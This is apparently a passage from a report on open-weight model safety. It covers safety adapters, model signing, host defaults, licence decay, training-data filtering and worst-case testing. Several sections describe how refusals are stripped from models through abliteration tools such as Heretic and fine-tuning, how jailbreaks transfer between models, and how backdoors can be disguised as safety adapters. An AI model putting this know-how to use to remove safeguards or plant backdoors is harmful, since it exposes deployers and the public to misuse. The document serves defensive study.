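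In the public demonstration *Granite Switch 4.1 8B*, the model drafts an answer and Guardian Core then checks it, reusing the stored results from the conversation. This reuse saves more computation in longer conversations, because the model processes only the new tokens for each check.

Granite Switch, the experimental tool behind this demonstration, combines a Granite model and a set of adapters into a single model. It adds a layer that detects control tokens and switches on the matching adapter. The developer who runs the tool chooses which adapters to include. The sample command on IBM's package page lists the Guardian Library and two others, but a developer could remove the Guardian Library. People who download the combined model get only the adapters the developer included.

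IBM also offers a ready-made combined model, described in *Granite Switch 4.1 8B Preview*, that includes the Guardian Library. Its adapters start only "on demand", when the chat template inserts a control token. According to the model card for *granite switch 4.0 350m demo*, a smaller model built with the same tool, "With no control token, the base model runs unmodified." A developer who downloads the combined model therefore has the safety adapter on disk, but it does nothing until the application calls it. The developer also has to decide how the application uses the score.

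It isn't clear how much better the safety adapters are than a well-written prompt. IBM Research reports that a different adapter, which checks whether a reply meets stated requirements, was right 84% of the time, compared with 51% for the same small model without it. Detecting harm is a different task, so Guardian Core may improve accuracy by more or less than this.

### Choosing how to package an adapter

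A creator has several decisions to make before publishing an adapter, and each option has a cost.

| Option | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Merge into the main weights | Active for everyone who loads the model | Each update means publishing all the weights again |
| Keep as a separate file | Small updates, and easy comparison with and without it | Users have to attach it |
| Steer the replies | Needs no software to act on a verdict | Can change ordinary replies |
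| Detect harm | Can leave ordinary replies untouched | Other software has to run it and act on the score |
| Fix the strength | Everyone gets the setting that the creator tested | Deployers can't adjust it for their product |
| Let users adjust the strength | Deployers can balance safety and usefulness | Someone can set it to zero, perhaps by mistake |

Whether to merge a safety adapter into the model depends on what the adapter does. Merging suits a steering adapter, but merging a detector such as Guardian Core would make the model produce scores instead of answers.

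The LoRA adapter from *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) is a good candidate for merging. It addresses jailbreaks that attackers develop on one open-weight model and then use on another. Such attacks often transfer because different models represent harmful prompts in similar ways. Wertheizer and colleagues trained the adapter to make a model's activations on those prompts less like another model's, while keeping its behaviour on ordinary prompts close to the original. Training took 15 to 30 minutes on one GPU. On a Mistral model, the adapter reduced the success rate of transferred attacks from 36% to 1.1%.

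Attacks aimed directly at the defended models succeeded more often than transferred attacks. The adapter reduced the success of direct attacks in 21 of 25 combinations of attack and model. But one method, which repeatedly rephrases the request, still worked 42% of the time on a Llama 3 model, down from 50% without the adapter. Attackers have full access to a model they download, so its creator should report results for direct attacks as well as transferred ones.

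A creator also needs to read some of the model's replies to harmless prompts before release. Wertheizer and colleagues found that a rival defence, Circuit Breakers, made 77% of a Llama 3 model's replies to such prompts incoherent. Counting refusals wouldn't have revealed this, because the incoherent replies weren't refusals.

The published package should include everything a stranger needs to run the adapter as its creator did:

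1. The exact version of the main model, since a new version may need a new adapter, as Apple's on-device model did.
2. The rank and the recommended α.
3. The chat template, with instructions on where to put untrusted text.
4. A few test prompts and the expected results, so that a deployer can confirm that the adapter is working.
5. Scores for attacks, including adaptive ones, and for ordinary tasks.
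6. The licence and a digital signature.

### What a signature can prove

The creator of a safety adapter can sign its files so that a deployer who finds it on a public website can check who made it and whether anyone has altered it. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* explains how to check Granite models. The user downloads a signature with the model and runs a program that compares it with the files. For recent models, the program also checks a chain of certificates that leads back to DigiCert, a company that vouches for the identity of signers. For older models, it checks that the signer used a particular IBM account.

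IBM describes model signing as experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing checks. The instructions cover IBM's Core Library of adapters but don't mention the Guardian Library. A company that wants to rely on Guardian Core should look for a signature on the copy it downloads and ask IBM if there isn't one.

For older Granite models, the signature check requires that nobody has added, removed or changed any file. Merging an adapter or combining several with Granite Switch creates new files, which the original signature can't cover. Whoever creates the new model has to sign it and should record which adapters went into it. A valid signature shows only where the files came from, not whether the adapter works or whether a host has switched it on.

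### Conflicts with other people's adapters

Deployers often add adapters for their own field, such as medicine or law. If a deployer attaches both a medical adapter and a safety adapter, the software adds both sets of changes to the same weights. This addition is always mathematically possible, but the resulting model may not behave as the makers of either adapter intended. The safety adapter's creator probably never tested the combination.

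Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, studied adapters for eight professional fields. When they trained adapters on professional material alone and attached them to seven models, 69.8% of harmful prompts succeeded. When they included safety examples in the training, the rate was 1.4%. These results show that an adapter's maker can easily add refusals during training, and that someone who downloads the adapter may have no sign that the refusals are missing. They don't show how much damage an adapter does to a model that already refuses harmful requests, because the models in the study had not been trained to refuse.

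Arazzi and colleagues also compared each unsafe adapter with its safe counterpart to see what the safety examples had changed. The changes in one field, such as medicine, were almost unrelated to those in another, such as law. This suggests that a creator can't publish one fixed safety adapter and expect it to repair every specialist adapter that people add later.

Arazzi and colleagues propose NeWTral, a program that repairs each adapter separately. It takes the adapter's weights and produces corrected ones, without needing the original training data. On average, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from about 70% to about 13% and kept about 88% of the adapter's specialist knowledge. It also worked on 12 of 14 adapters that the team downloaded from a public website. However, a new version has to be trained for each main model, and 13% is still far worse than the 1.4% achieved by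 training the adapter safely in the first place. Arazzi and colleagues don't claim that NeWTral stops a publisher who designs an adapter to defeat it.

Besides leaving out refusals, a malicious publisher may add a hidden backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can put one in an adapter or a full model and wait for people to download it. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the backdoor unless a test prompt contains the trigger. Labelling the file a safety adapter would be a good disguise, because people install safety adapters to be safer. Li and colleagues also found that defences designed for one stage, such as before or during training, rarely stop attacks from another.

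A deployer can reduce these risks by taking adapters only from publishers it can identify and rerunning its safety tests with every adapter attached. If it trains its own specialist adapter, it should include safety examples in the training data.

### Whether anyone ships a safety adapter switched on

Meta and IBM both leave it to users to turn on their safety adapters. Meta's users have to request the adapter, attach it and format their prompts correctly. IBM's users can download a model that already contains one, but their software still has to call it. LoRA-Guard and Apple's side networks are research designs rather than products. The Hugging Face page for Meta's smaller adapter lists no company that runs it as a service and shows only about 1,000 downloads in a month.

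Some creators may have trained a safety adapter, merged it into the model and published the result without saying so. Users would then get the protection automatically, but to outsiders it would look like any other safety training.

Meta could make its defence the default by publishing a model with the adapter already merged in as the main download and offering the original Llama weights as the alternative. Developers would still have to put outside text in the input role, but they could no longer forget to attach the adapter. An honest deployer has little reason to prefer the undefended version when the defence reduces ordinary performance as little as it did for the 70-billion-parameter model.

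IBM can't do the same with Guardian Core, because a detector needs software to call it and use its score to release or hold back a reply. To switch it on by default, IBM would have to build those steps into the programs people use to run its models, or persuade the hosts and developers who maintain those programs to do it.

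## Setting defaults in hosting services, software libraries and model repositories

Open-weight models used in products are usually downloaded from a repository such as Hugging Face. A hosting service then runs the model, or the deployer runs it with a program called a runtime, which loads the weights and generates text. The model's creator, the repository, the host and the runtime's developers can each choose settings that the deployer gets without asking.

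### The safety checker in Stable Diffusion

An early example is the safety checker for Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights became public in August 2022. Many developers ran the model with Diffusers, Hugging Face's free software library, which loaded the checker along with the model. The checker converted each finished image into a list of numbers and compared that list with stored lists representing 17 unwanted concepts. If the image was too similar to any of them, the library returned a black image instead.

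The safety checker in the Diffusers library filtered images by default. Developers could turn it off by changing one argument in the code that loaded the model, and the library then printed a warning. Programs that ran the weights without Diffusers had no checker unless their developers added one.

The checker screened for sexual content but not violence. Its makers published the 17 concepts only as numbers, so a deployer couldn't easily see what the checker covered or adjust it for a particular product. It still kept developers who hadn't thought about nudity from accidentally showing it to customers.

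### What creators supply with the weights

Language model creators have mostly left this kind of packaging to others. The table lists the main safety measure, besides training, that creators provided for each of eight models released between 2024 and 2026. One of them is Apertus 1.5, an open Swiss model whose technical report, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), sets out its release terms.

| Model | Main safety measure besides training | Who has to act for it to work |
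|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Separate guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard | Host or deployer installs it |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | Llama Guard models and the SecAlign adapter | Host or deployer installs them |
| Gemma 2 (Google) | ShieldGemma guard models | Host or deployer installs them |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Qwen3Guard models | Host or deployer installs them |
| DeepSeek-R1 | A review prompt for developers to copy | Developer builds a filter around it |
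| Granite 4.1 (IBM) | Adapters that score prompts and replies | Application calls them and uses the score |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Testing by vetted partners before the weights came out | Z.ai, before release |
| Apertus 1.5 (Swiss AI) | Acceptable-use policy that downloaders must accept | Downloader follows it |

For the first six models, a developer who only loads the weights gets just the refusals the creator trained into them. These refusals can be weak, as R1's were in DeepSeek's own tests.

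Z.ai's staged release gave security partners time to examine GLM-5.3, but it doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. The Apertus team records each person's agreement to the policy before allowing a download. The team also published two documents for the EU's rules on general-purpose models, but these cover training data, transparency and copyright, so they are of little use to a deployer who wants to know how to filter requests.

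Creators differ so much partly because they have not agreed on what a release should include. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight model governance, finds no commonly adopted industry standard for deciding when and how to release a model. The EU's voluntary code of practice encourages creators to put safeguards in place before release, document the model clearly and tell downstream users about the risks. Tse and colleagues describe publishing a safety classifier alongside the weights, technical report and benchmarks as good practice. A creator can follow all of this advice without turning on a safety layer for the people who download the model.

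### What hosts and runtimes switch on

OpenAI released gpt-oss on Hugging Face and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry at the same time, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). Deployers could therefore download the files or use Microsoft's hosting service, which might add its own filters.

The big hosts had different safety defaults in 2025. Customers who called an open model through Azure's serverless service got Microsoft's filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm unless they changed the settings. Those who ran the same model on dedicated Azure machines had to connect the filters themselves. Google ran Llama Guard by default on the Llama models it hosted on Vertex AI, and customers could turn it off. On Amazon Bedrock, customers had to create a filter, which Amazon calls a guardrail, and attach it to their requests.

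A travel company that moved its booking assistant from Azure to Bedrock could therefore have lost a filter without ever knowing it had one. The assistant would have kept answering ordinary questions, but a few test prompts that a filter should block would reveal the change. A host's filter often returns an error or a special code, whereas a model's refusal arrives as ordinary text.

vLLM, a runtime for serving models to many users, and Ollama, which is popular for running models on personal computers, leave filtering to whoever sets them up. Both load the weights and format the conversation, but neither runs a guard model unless someone adds one. Ollama packages can also contain standing instructions for the model, so the person who made the package sets another default.

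Meta's SecAlign adapter also depends on the runtime's settings. The developer has to start vLLM with adapter support on and allow a rank of at least 64, as the sample code from Chen and colleagues does, then name the adapter in each request and use its chat template. If a host runs vLLM with adapter support off, its customers can't turn SecAlign on through their requests. A host that wanted to protect everyone could attach the adapter to all requests or serve a merged model.

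Hosts can also leave safeguards off by default. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup advertising AI that "doesn't say no". A month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the startup launched a version of the model without many of the usual safeguards, for offensive security work and for testing AI agents. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that people can use it through a web browser or an API. Customers who want guardrails can set up their own in the company's moderation layer.

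One founder argues that defenders need to imitate attackers to keep up with them. Some security firms agree that such models are valuable for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves. Critics expect people to use the service for harm. At launch, the company was working on ways to prevent violence but had no robust identity checks, unlike Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for vetted security professionals.

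A service like this weakens one practical limit on misuse, the cost of running a model as large as GLM-5.3. Customers who rent access don't need their own hardware or the skill to remove the safeguards. But the host could monitor its customers and close their accounts.

### How many people use a safety adapter

An August 2026 copy of the Hugging Face page for the smaller SecAlign adapter shows 1,048 downloads in the previous month. The Llama model it modifies had millions of downloads a month in 2025. Although these figures come from different years, people evidently download the original thousands of times for each download of the adapter. The adapter is one of 2,835 listed on the page for the same Llama model, and only two demonstration apps on Hugging Face use it.

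Downloads are a poor measure of use. A company might download a model once and serve it to a million customers, or its servers might download the same files every time they restart. A download by a researcher who wants to attack the adapter counts the same as one by a deployer who wants its protection. Meta also asks for personal details before a download, which probably discourages casual users of the adapter.

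These problems affect the figures for both models, and they would have to distort one far more than the other to explain so large a gap. Probably few people who run this Llama model use the adapter. But many of them may not need it, because a chatbot that never reads web pages, emails or other outside text faces little risk from prompt injection. A better comparison would include only applications that read untrusted text, but download figures don't identify those.

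### Models with their safeguards removed

People who want a model without safeguards have far more choice than they did in 2024. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, counts more than 6,000 "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counts more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July. The second count includes more tags, so the difference doesn't show how many models people added between May and July.

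Neither figure measures how many people use these models. People often upload compressed copies of a model as separate entries, so one altered model can be counted several times. The counts also rely on labels, so they would miss a model whose uploader didn't mention that its refusals had been removed.

Part of the increase comes from better tools. Heretic, named in one of those tags, is a free program that automates abliteration. WXXI News reports that it takes two lines of instructions and can finish in a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says that this used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can now do it.

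An abliterated copy answers harmful requests by default, even for a user who knows nothing about AI. On one cybercrime forum, a user who wanted help with scam calls asked how to get around a model's guardrails, and another user recommended Heretic. In a pro-ISIS chat room, someone claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. These are anecdotes, and better evidence is hard to collect because creators can't see how people use models on their own computers.

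Abliterated models also have legitimate uses. Schwartz mentions catching criminals and cybersecurity research, and Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre, says police could use them to simulate possible attacks. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, regards AI models as tools like search engines and objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable.

### Hugging Face's rules and how it applies them

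A repository decides which models are easy to find. Tse and colleagues think that once a creator has published a model's weights, distribution platforms and deployers are the main parties still able to check users' identities or monitor use.

Hugging Face's content policy gives the company broad powers and bans sexual material involving minors and anything illegal. It also requires users to take steps, before uploading, to minimise the risk that their content could help generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archive of the document, lists this as a duty of Australian users, so it may not apply everywhere. The archived version is dated April 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to it by October 2026.

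Hugging Face's policy lets it remove content, block access to it, suspend the uploader's account or, more mildly, "unrank" the content. The company can also act against models that don't clearly fall into any banned category, and ConductAtlas notes that the clause allowing this gives no criteria or process for doing so. Uploaders who disagree with a decision can complain to the company or go to an independent dispute body.

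Hugging Face has used milder measures before. In June 2022 a YouTuber, Yannic Kilcher, uploaded GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an notoriously offensive forum. Hugging Face had no content policy that covered it. Three days later its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but was willing to leave the model online if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the features that let visitors try or deploy it with a click. Researchers would still have had access to the weights, but the model would have been harder for everyone else to use. Hugging Face later blocked downloads as well.

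Removing content from one site doesn't necessarily make it unavailable. In 2025 Civitai, another model-sharing site, banned models that imitate real people after pressure from payment companies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai gave uploaders short notice, and that users organised on Discord, a chat service, to copy the models to Hugging Face before Civitai removed them.

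Transformer asked Hugging Face about such models that July for its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. A spokeswoman replied that staff were always working to identify content that broke the rules, including content that people reported. She didn't answer when asked further whether Hugging Face searched for these models itself or relied on others to report them.

In November 2026, Stokel-Walker also found that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but that many others with their safeguards removed were still available. He questions whether the company is following its own policy on uncensored models, and thinks Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face makes this more important. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security firm CrowdStrike, told him that abliterated models were "certainly problematic".

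Rules for abliterated language models, whose refusals have been removed, are harder to write than rules for sexual images of real people. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* explains that the company's rules rest partly on consent, including people's consent to how others represent them. An image model built to undress a particular celebrity clearly violates that principle. An abliterated general-purpose language model doesn't represent anyone, and both security testers and fraudsters can use it. According to WXXI News, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that platforms can restrict models specifically trained for "harmful purposes". That would cover a model marketed for attacks, but perhaps not one that answers every question.

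GitHub, where Weidmann publishes Heretic's code, has more detailed rules for security research that attackers could also use. When it restricts a project, it makes the restriction temporary where feasible, tries to contact the owners and lets them appeal. It also recommends that owners put a clear warning in the project's description. GitHub wrote these rules for malicious code and exploits, but a model repository could adapt them.

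Removing every abliterated model would inconvenience legitimate users and wouldn't stop anyone who can run Heretic. Weidmann is already working to keep his tool available if platforms start taking such models down. A better default for general-purpose abliterated models would be to rank them lower in search results and require people to request access. Researchers could still get them, and a casual visitor would be more likely to find the original model first. Removal is easier to justify for models whose makers advertise them for crime.

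A repository can also warn people before they download a model. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes in *Hugging Face* that the security company Protect AI scans models on that site for malicious code and that users can see the results before downloading. The scans look for code that could harm the user's computer, so a model that refuses nothing can still pass. A label showing how a model responds to a standard set of harmful requests would help honest deployers avoid altered copies. It would also help people looking for those copies, but existing tags already help them.

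### Whether use restrictions survive in later versions

Some model creators try to control misuse with a licence. Llama 3.1's licence includes an acceptable-use policy, and Google publishes its Gemma 2 weights under terms that forbid certain uses. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that these terms also apply to anyone who distributes a model derived from the original, and that requirements differ between model families. A company that publishes a fine-tuned Llama model, for example, must follow Meta's rules on naming and attribution as well as its restrictions on use.

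Most open-weight models have no such restrictions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examines 500 model pages on Hugging Face and finds that 17.8% of the models have custom licences with use restrictions and another 3.4% are Gemma models with a separate policy. Many of the others use standard open-source licences such as Apache 2.0, which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss. DeepSeek V4 and recent Qwen text models also have permissive licences, according to *Open-Weight Licenses Are a Compliance Minefield Your Team Hasn't Mapped* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co.

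Apache 2.0 is hard to combine with a use policy. The licence grants broad rights unconditionally and lists everything a person must do when passing on a copy. The paper on model cards concludes that these terms leave no legal way to limit later use. Apertus 1.5 has both an Apache licence and a use policy, and people who download it from the official page must first agree to the policy. Someone who gets a copy from one of them may never see it.

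Even when a creator puts restrictions in a model's licence, models derived from it often don't mention them. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, examined all 2,142,823 public models on Hugging Face in October 2025. They used the model pages to identify just over a million links between models and their derivatives. They then traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with visible use restrictions.

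Xu and colleagues estimate that the share of a model's descendants with visible restrictions halves every 1.31 steps, where each fine-tuning, compression or merge counts as one step. A model's abilities pass to the next version automatically through the weights, but a restriction stays visible only if each new uploader writes it down again.

They also asked how often an outsider could work out from public information which restrictions apply to a model. This is impossible if the model has no recognisable licence, and doubtful if one of its ancestors has none. After one step, an outsider could work it out for only 38% of models. The share rose above half at some points between two and four steps, but fell to 9% by seven steps.

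Suppose the travel company downloads a compressed copy of a fine-tuned Llama model. That copy is two steps from Meta's original, and its page may not mention Meta's policy. Meta's terms still apply when an uploader forgets to copy them, so the company could be breaking a rule it had no easy way to find. Xu and colleagues stress that they measured public evidence rather than legal force.

Merging models with different terms makes the problem slightly worse. Merged models switched to a permissive licence 6.6% of the time when only some of their parents had restrictions, compared with 4.5% when all of them did. Xu and colleagues couldn't rule out that the difference partly reflects the models' ages. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), another study of Hugging Face, also finds that derived models tend to move from restrictive or commercial licences towards permissive ones, sometimes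 contrary to the original terms.

Ordinary software retains restrictive licence terms better than the models do. Xu and colleagues compared the models with packages on PyPI, the main repository for the Python programming language. The share of restrictive terms also fell there over the first two steps, but then levelled off. A software package lists its dependencies in a form that other programs can read, so a tool can trace their licences automatically.

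Hugging Face could change the default for models with no licence information. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule that gives such a model the strictest licence among its parents. This did not change the number of steps over which an outsider could trace restrictions unless the platform applied the rule to at least half of these models, because many have no ancestor with a known licence. A second rule worked better. It required every model to declare a licence and treated a model as restricted if it had no licence to inherit. When the platform applied this rule to three-quarters of the models with missing information, an outsider could trace restrictions over about 20 steps on average, up from seven, although individual simulations ranged from eight to more than 30.

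The second rule would assign restrictions to some models whose creators never wanted any, so the label would be clear but sometimes wrong. Asking uploaders to choose a licence before they publish would avoid this, but it would be somewhat inconvenient. Xu and colleagues also suggest storing licence information in the weights themselves or in a register that the platform maintains, but these methods are still at an early stage.

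Licence restrictions are even less likely to survive when someone builds a model into an application. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), which traces licences from Hugging Face to software on GitHub, finds that licences written specifically for AI, many of which prohibit uses such as surveillance, carry over in only 4.2% of cases. It advises developers to check the licences of a model's training data too, but only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets in a form that software can read. Deployers should therefore trace a model back to its original creator and read the terms there. They should also test whether the model's refusals still work, since a copy can keep the original licence after someone has removed every safeguard.

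## Protecting and testing open weights after the safety layer is removed

An operator who has a model's weights can run it without the external filters and can usually remove its refusals with little effort. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of training examples was enough to do this. Many operators can instead download one of the thousands of altered models on Hugging Face.

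Protection against such an operator depends on limiting the model's abilities, because the operator can remove its refusals. A model that refuses to discuss a dangerous virus may still have learned a lot about it, and anyone who removes the refusal gets that knowledge. The operator gains much less if the model never learned about the virus. Researchers have tried several ways of limiting a model's abilities, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes technical safeguards for open-weight models as immature.

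### Filtering dangerous subjects out of the training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from huge amounts of text. Casper and colleagues note that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards, so a creator may do better to leave a dangerous subject out of the training text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with biology related to weapons.

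The filter had two stages. Software first searched each document for words from a list, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of these words, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data. A small classifier could then separate sensitive material from ordinary biology in the rest. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the main model.

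In practice, the team used the classifier only for the last part of the training data. For the main part, they discarded everything the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents and included a lot of harmless science. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on the original.

O'Brien and colleagues compared the models on WMDP-Bio, a public test of biology knowledge that is fairly harmless but related to weapons. Each question has four options, and always choosing the longest one scores 46%, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also made a harder version that doesn't show the options together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

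The team then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of sensitive biology, over 10,000 steps, to try to restore the missing knowledge, but the models substantially resisted relearning it. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its own activations when it processes harmful text. It quickly stopped working even when the further training used ordinary Wikipedia articles, though training on those articles had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of sensitive biology.

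Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier results, but an attacker could afford far more. The training took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can run 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They think finding good training material may be harder, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That cost would stop many individuals, but a well-funded group could pay it once and then share the altered model.

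### Where filtering fails

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using it, but no combination of defences held up when a model was both trained further and given the abstract.

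This matters for agents that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with such a search tool could read the documents without the model's help. That is a fair point when the person needs a single fact, but a novice may need help to understand a technical paper or combine information from several.

Filtering also seems to limit harmful knowledge but not harmful behaviour. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because a model needs precise facts, found in few documents, to answer a question about virology, but doesn't need rare facts to be abusive or to agree to a harmful request.

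Filtering may be harder to apply to cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. They also report that filtering has worked better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics.

OpenAI had less success with its filtering. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that the company filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company hadn't cut in this way. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss did about as well on biology.

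The two results don't necessarily conflict. O'Brien and colleagues discarded nearly every document that mentioned the subject, whereas training data with half as much biology may still contain each important fact many times. The two models in the gpt-oss comparison may also have differed in other ways. A creator who wants to rely on filtering should therefore test whether it worked, since a company that says it "filtered the data" could have used either approach.

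### Tamper-resistant training, withheld capabilities and locks

Tamper-resistant training is meant to protect a model that has already learned something dangerous. The best-known method, TAR (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024), trains the model against simulated attackers. According to Tse and colleagues, the goal of such methods is to make removing a safeguard take about as much effort as retraining the model.

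The evidence so far is discouraging. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate to run. They cite two earlier studies in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. Unlearning, a related approach, is meant to erase knowledge after training. Tse and colleagues report that it tends to hide the knowledge instead, and that training on as few as ten unrelated examples has restored it.

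Qi and colleagues, who ran one of the studies of TAR in 2024, also found that tests of durability can mislead. If a safeguard survives one method of fine-tuning, the creator has learned only that this method failed, perhaps because the safeguard was designed with it in mind. A better test uses several methods, repeats each one and reports the most successful attempt. O'Brien and colleagues ran four fine-tuning attacks and reported the average, which is useful for comparing defences, but a real attacker would keep only the best result.

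A creator could also train a model so that a dangerous capability sits in a separate module, then leave that module out of the release. Roland and colleagues, at Anthropic and elsewhere, recently demonstrated this, but only at small scale, according to Tse and colleagues. If it works for larger models, a creator could, for example, publish weights without advanced virology and offer the complete model to vetted scientists through an API.

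Hardware and cryptographic locks would encrypt the weights and let a graphics processor run or modify the model only after authorised decryption. Nobody has demonstrated this for a leading model. It would also change what open release means, because someone would have to issue the keys and could refuse a user. A locked model would be closer to Apple's on-device model than to gpt-oss.

| Method | Best result so far | Main weakness | Maturity |
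|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Resisted 10,000 steps of further training | Fails when someone supplies the missing information | Promising in small models, little effect in gpt-oss |
| Tamper-resistant training | Typically resists a few hundred steps at most | Tests can overstate it, and it can damage ordinary performance | Research |
| Withheld modules | Separated selected capabilities in small models | The creator has to choose the capabilities before training | Early research |
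| Hardware and cryptographic locks | None on a leading model | Someone has to control the keys | Mostly proposals |

A creator releasing a large model today can't count on any of these methods to contain a serious danger, so it has to find out what the model can do with the safeguards removed.

### Testing four configurations

Many creators don't test how their open-weight models behave once the safety layer is removed. Wallace and colleagues criticise recent open-weight releases for estimating harm from how often the released model refuses unsafe requests, since determined attackers will modify the model. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that existing evaluation practices, designed largely for closed models, miss risks specific to open weights. They propose four practices for making testing proportional to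 those risks. Of 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, only one followed all four, and most followed none.

A creator can cover the main cases by testing its model in four configurations. The limits in the last column are suggestions, not an established standard.

| Configuration | What to measure | Result that should stop release |
|---|---|---|
| As shipped, with the default layers on | Harmful replies to plain requests and jailbreaks, false refusals and ordinary performance | Harmful replies exceed a limit that the creator set before testing |
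| Optional layers off | The same | The creator's safety claims are true only with a layer that users can leave out |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | The same, after training on several harmless datasets | Harmless training exposes a capability for severe harm |
| Worst case | What the model can do in dangerous fields without refusals, and with extra training, tools and reference documents | The capability reaches the creator's limit, or the test can't rule that out |

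The first configuration shows what users get if they change nothing. The second shows what happens when a developer loads the weights but doesn't install the guard model or attach the adapter. If the second configuration's results are much worse, the creator can merge the adapter into the weights, improve the refusals or correct its claims.

The third configuration represents an honest deployer, such as the travel company training a model on its past conversations with customers. Models often lose some refusals after such training, so a rule against any loss would stop almost every release. The creator should publish the size of the loss so that deployers know what to test for. The creator should stop the release if an honest deployer could unknowingly make the model capable of severe harm.

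To test the worst case, testers try to get as much dangerous capability out of the model as a capable attacker could. They should give the model reference documents, since doing so defeated the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. They also have to decide how much money and skill to assume the attacker has. Tse and colleagues distinguish four levels, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to groups with resources comparable to the developer's own. A small creator can't imitate the most capable group, so its tests may miss abilities that group could find, and it should set its limit lower to allow for this.

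The creator can often fix a failure in the first three configurations by improving a safeguard. This doesn't work for the worst case, in which the attacker has already removed every safeguard that can be removed. The creator would then have to reduce the capability itself, for example by filtering the training data and retraining, or keep the weights private.

### The safety gap

The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Tse and colleagues recommend estimating it before training begins, because the gap tends to widen as models get larger. A creator who makes a model much bigger but keeps the same refusal training therefore relies more on those refusals.

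In an invented example, a creator has 100 tasks, each representing a difficult step in a cyberattack, and has decided not to release any model that can complete 50 or more of them.

| Configuration | Tasks completed (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| As shipped | 4 |
| Optional layers off | 10 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 22 |
| Worst case | 46 |

The safety gap is 46 − 4 = 42 percentage points. Leaving out the optional layers accounts for 6 points, ordinary fine-tuning for 12, and a deliberate attack for the remaining 24.

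The gap measures how much a creator relies on safeguards that people can remove, so a model with no safeguards has no gap. A large gap doesn't by itself make a model dangerous to release. If the creator improved the refusals so that the shipped model completed only one task, the gap would grow to 45 points, but an attacker would gain nothing. The decision to release should depend mainly on the worst-case score.

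In this example, the model's score of 46 is too close to the limit of 50 to be sure that the model is below it. With 100 tasks, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the model's true success rate on tasks like these could be anywhere from 36% to 56%. Testing 1,000 similar tasks would narrow the margin to about 3 points. If the model still completed 46%, chance would no longer be a good reason to doubt that it was below the limit. But extra tasks would not rule out the possibility that the testers had missed a better way of using the model.

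### Scoring the answers correctly

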